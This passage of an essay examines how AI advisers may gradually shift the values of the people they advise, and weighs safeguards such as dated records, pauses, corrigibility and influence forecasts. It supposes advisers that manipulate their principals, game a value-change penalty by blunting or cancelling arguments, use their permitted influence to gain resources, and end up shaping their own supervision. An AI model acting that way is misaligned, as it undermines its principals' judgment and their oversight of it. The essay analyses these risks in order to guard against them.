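MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters, meaning stable dispositions that affect how a system handles ethically significant situations. That variety would help reduce drift. But they expect only a handful of leading companies, perhaps just one at the crucial time, and these companies may copy one another. Training some advisers on deliberately different texts would make them more independent of one another, but would probably make some of them worse advisers.

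### Records, abstention and delay

None of these measures shows whether small shifts are adding up. To track that, each principal could write a dated account of her values, without AI help, before the first consultation and again every few months. Answers to concrete cases would be more useful than statements of principle, because "I care about future generations" could remain true of Ada while her willingness to act on it tripled.

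Dated records take little effort and make the check on Ada's January weight possible, but Ada will read her old answers with her new understanding and may dismiss them as naive. Writing the answers down may also make her hold those views more firmly, if people adjust their views to match what they have written, as may have happened in the co-writing experiments.

If one member does not consult the adviser, the others can compare their values with his. The comparison is weak, because he is only one person and his own values will change for other reasons. He will also hear the adviser's arguments from his colleagues, unless they stop discussing the subject with him. And he votes with worse information than he could have had, on a matter that affects millions of people.

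Delay before an irreversible decision lets temporary effects fade. Sweden's parliament, for example, can normally amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. The simple model of repeated consultations gives some idea of what a pause could do. Suppose the principals stop after 1,000 consultations with the same bias as before, while friends, books and experience keep removing drift at the same weekly rate. A larger k means these other influences are stronger.

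| k | Drift when the pause begins | After 10 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | almost none |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The pause helps isolated groups least, even though they need it most. If the principals keep consulting the adviser during the pause, it has no benefit, and they may drift further. The model also counts everything the adviser has taught them as drift, so a pause without consultation could let good arguments fade along with arbitrary influence. Writing the arguments down would help preserve them.

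Waiting is also not neutral between the options. If the 50 million early deaths that A would prevent are spread evenly over 25 years, a 26-week pause would let a million of them happen. The group could start on the parts of A that it could later stop, but this would set a precedent in A's favour.

### Limits built into the adviser

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building systems whose only overriding goal is to help their principals guide, correct and control them. Such a system would volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws, and would stop to ask before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. The paper is a research agenda that includes tests for gradual manipulation of the principal but leaves systems with several principals to later work.

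One of their examples shows a limit of the approach. A system learning English tells its principal so and promises to do its best to forget the language if learning it was a mistake. The adviser could likewise promise to try to undo changes to itself, but it can't make Ada forget an argument she has understood.

A more direct safeguard penalises the adviser for any change in its principals' values, measured against Harms's baseline of the values they would hold if the adviser did nothing. This would discourage drift from every source, including influence that serves no goal, but it would also penalise teaching. If a principal asked for an introduction to moral philosophy, the adviser would minimise its penalty by making the introduction too dull to change anyone's mind, or by following each good argument with something that cancelled its effect.

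A reader commenting on a post by Harms suggested a compromise in which the AI would consider the straightforward ways to carry out an instruction and avoid those with unusually large influence on the principal's values. A request to "teach me about philosophy" would then permit the amount of influence typical of such teaching. The AI wouldn't try to protect the principal from every new idea, but it would check with him if it expected to influence him more or less than he wanted.

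The reply raised the possibility that a propagandist gives resources to AI systems that brainwash their principals. An AI allowed a fixed amount of influence might use all of it to get those resources. The reader agreed that the way the AI uses its influence should also be unsurprising for the task. Another comment pointed out that the AI shouldn't necessarily refuse such an offer on its own, since the principal might welcome it. For example, if an insurance company offers a man money to give up smoking, the AI could tell him about the offer and let him choose.

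The proposal seems good at excluding extreme cases, but it does much less to reduce steady bias. Suppose the adviser drafts 100 acceptable explanations of the reserve. Most would move Ada about 0.01 units towards C, and a few would move her 0.1. The rule excludes those few, and the adviser gives her a typical one. If nothing pulls her back, 1,000 typical explanations still move her ten units, because the adviser's habits shape even its typical explanations.

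The adviser could instead state which way each answer is likely to move its listener. This should be partly feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would be persuasive. Such a forecast would also be more specific than the general warnings that failed to protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. The principals could check the forecasts against their dated records, and they would have good reason to consult the adviser less if it regularly underestimated its own influence.

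Hearing a forecast can change how the advice affects Ada. She may resist because she dislikes being predictable, or take "this will probably move you towards C" as a recommendation. Even a correct forecast doesn't settle whether she should change her view. Dai's adviser, which is sincere but judges moral arguments in a skewed way, could predict her new view accurately and wrongly believe that she was learning.

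### What developers and researchers have written

Developers already publish rules on how their systems should influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. As of June 2026, it told Claude not to create false impressions through "deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature", and to change beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It also asked Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because nudging very many people could make their opinions more alike.

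Anthropic adds a practical test for manipulation. It is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. An adviser can apply this test only to influence it has noticed, so it would work on the scheming valet but not on the adviser that unknowingly explains B badly. The constitution says reliance on AI can be healthy if people's trust responds to how reliable the AI is. For moral advice, someone would first have to find a way to measure that reliability.

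OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five central values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a firm default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one just from a guess about what they would like to hear.

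Infobae also describes an example close to the principals' problem. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. Ada's adviser could do the same with the weight she gives later lives. But it would have to know that it was relying on an assumption, and Ada would need some view of her own to correct it with.

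The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks style should adapt to each user. This could help Bruno, who needs someone to express his values in terms he recognises. It could also reinforce a habit. If Ada responds well to arguments that count lives, she will get more of those arguments, and she will hear less often about considerations that aren't expressed in numbers.

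Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, finds OpenAI's new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about hard cases. Value drift is one of those hard cases. The rules also describe what the companies are aiming for, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect them.

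Forethought's two papers propose that developers go further. MacAskill and Davidson want companies to put much more work into AI character, and they discuss having AIs encourage users to think carefully about their values and not lock into a narrow worldview. They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave little room for such choices, but reply that people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have weak views both on the parties and on how to think about the question, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. This latitude makes drift possible, but it also gives developers a chance to reduce drift without giving up much.

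Under the April note's draft rules, an adviser should widen the options, ask whether an important decision needs more time or more people, and openly flag ethical considerations the user may have missed. It should do this sparingly, because users may find it preachy. The draft suggests asking whether the user would thank the adviser "either now or in hindsight".

A principal's later approval is a poor test for drift, since someone whose values have changed may be grateful for the change. The advice to flag missing ethical considerations also gives the adviser another choice to make, because it must decide which ones to raise. In one of the note's model answers, the adviser leans towards more computing power for AI safety research and admits that this partly reflects its view of what would benefit society. Admitting this is better than hidden steering, but an adviser with such a view is less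 neutral than the one advising the three principals.

### Deciding between A, B and C

Suppose the principals adopt most of these measures. In January, before consulting the adviser, each writes down a ranking and answers 20 test cases. Ada puts A first and gives a later life a weight of 0.2. Bruno agrees not to consult the adviser for a year and gets his facts from human staff.

The adviser circulates a shortlist with a note on what it omitted, and outsiders add the option of an equal three-way split. AI systems from three developers then each argue in turn for A, B and C, producing nine cases of 12 claims each. The principals can then see whether B does badly whichever system argues for it, or only when one particular system does. Scientists and explorers read the cases for B and send back two that miss the point.

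By the end of June, Ada gives a later life a weight of 0.6. With the facts she had in January, C now leads A by 60 to 50. The adviser had forecast a weight of 0.3, so it underestimated its influence on her. Ada then spends a week with another developer's system, and her weight drops to 0.45, which puts A ahead again by 50 to 45. Her ranking evidently depends on which system she has talked to lately, and the group decides not to commit yet.

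For the next 26 weeks, nobody consults any AI system about the choice. Meanwhile, the group devotes a third of the energy to A on terms it can cancel. If this saves a third of the lives, the pause still causes about 670,000 early deaths. In December, Ada's weight is 0.3 and she ranks A first, while Bruno still prefers B and Cleo prefers C. Each ranks the equal split second, so the split wins whatever the order of the votes. They adopt it for ten years, after which it lapses unless they renew it.

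These measures have kept the group from building the whole reserve based on a view that Ada held for a few weeks. Her weight is still 0.1 higher than it was in January, and nobody can say whether the increase comes from something she learned or from the adviser's lingering influence. If all three developers' systems undervalue the same consideration, the nine cases will have undervalued it too. Bruno's year of abstention would not reveal this, because he has heard Ada and Cleo repeat the arguments at dinner.

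The principals would also have to choose the developers, the test cases, the limit of 12 claims and the length of the pause. They would be tempted to ask the adviser to make these choices, since it probably knows more than anyone else about how people make decisions. The adviser would then be shaping its own supervision. If the principals design the safeguards themselves, they avoid this problem but may well design them worse.
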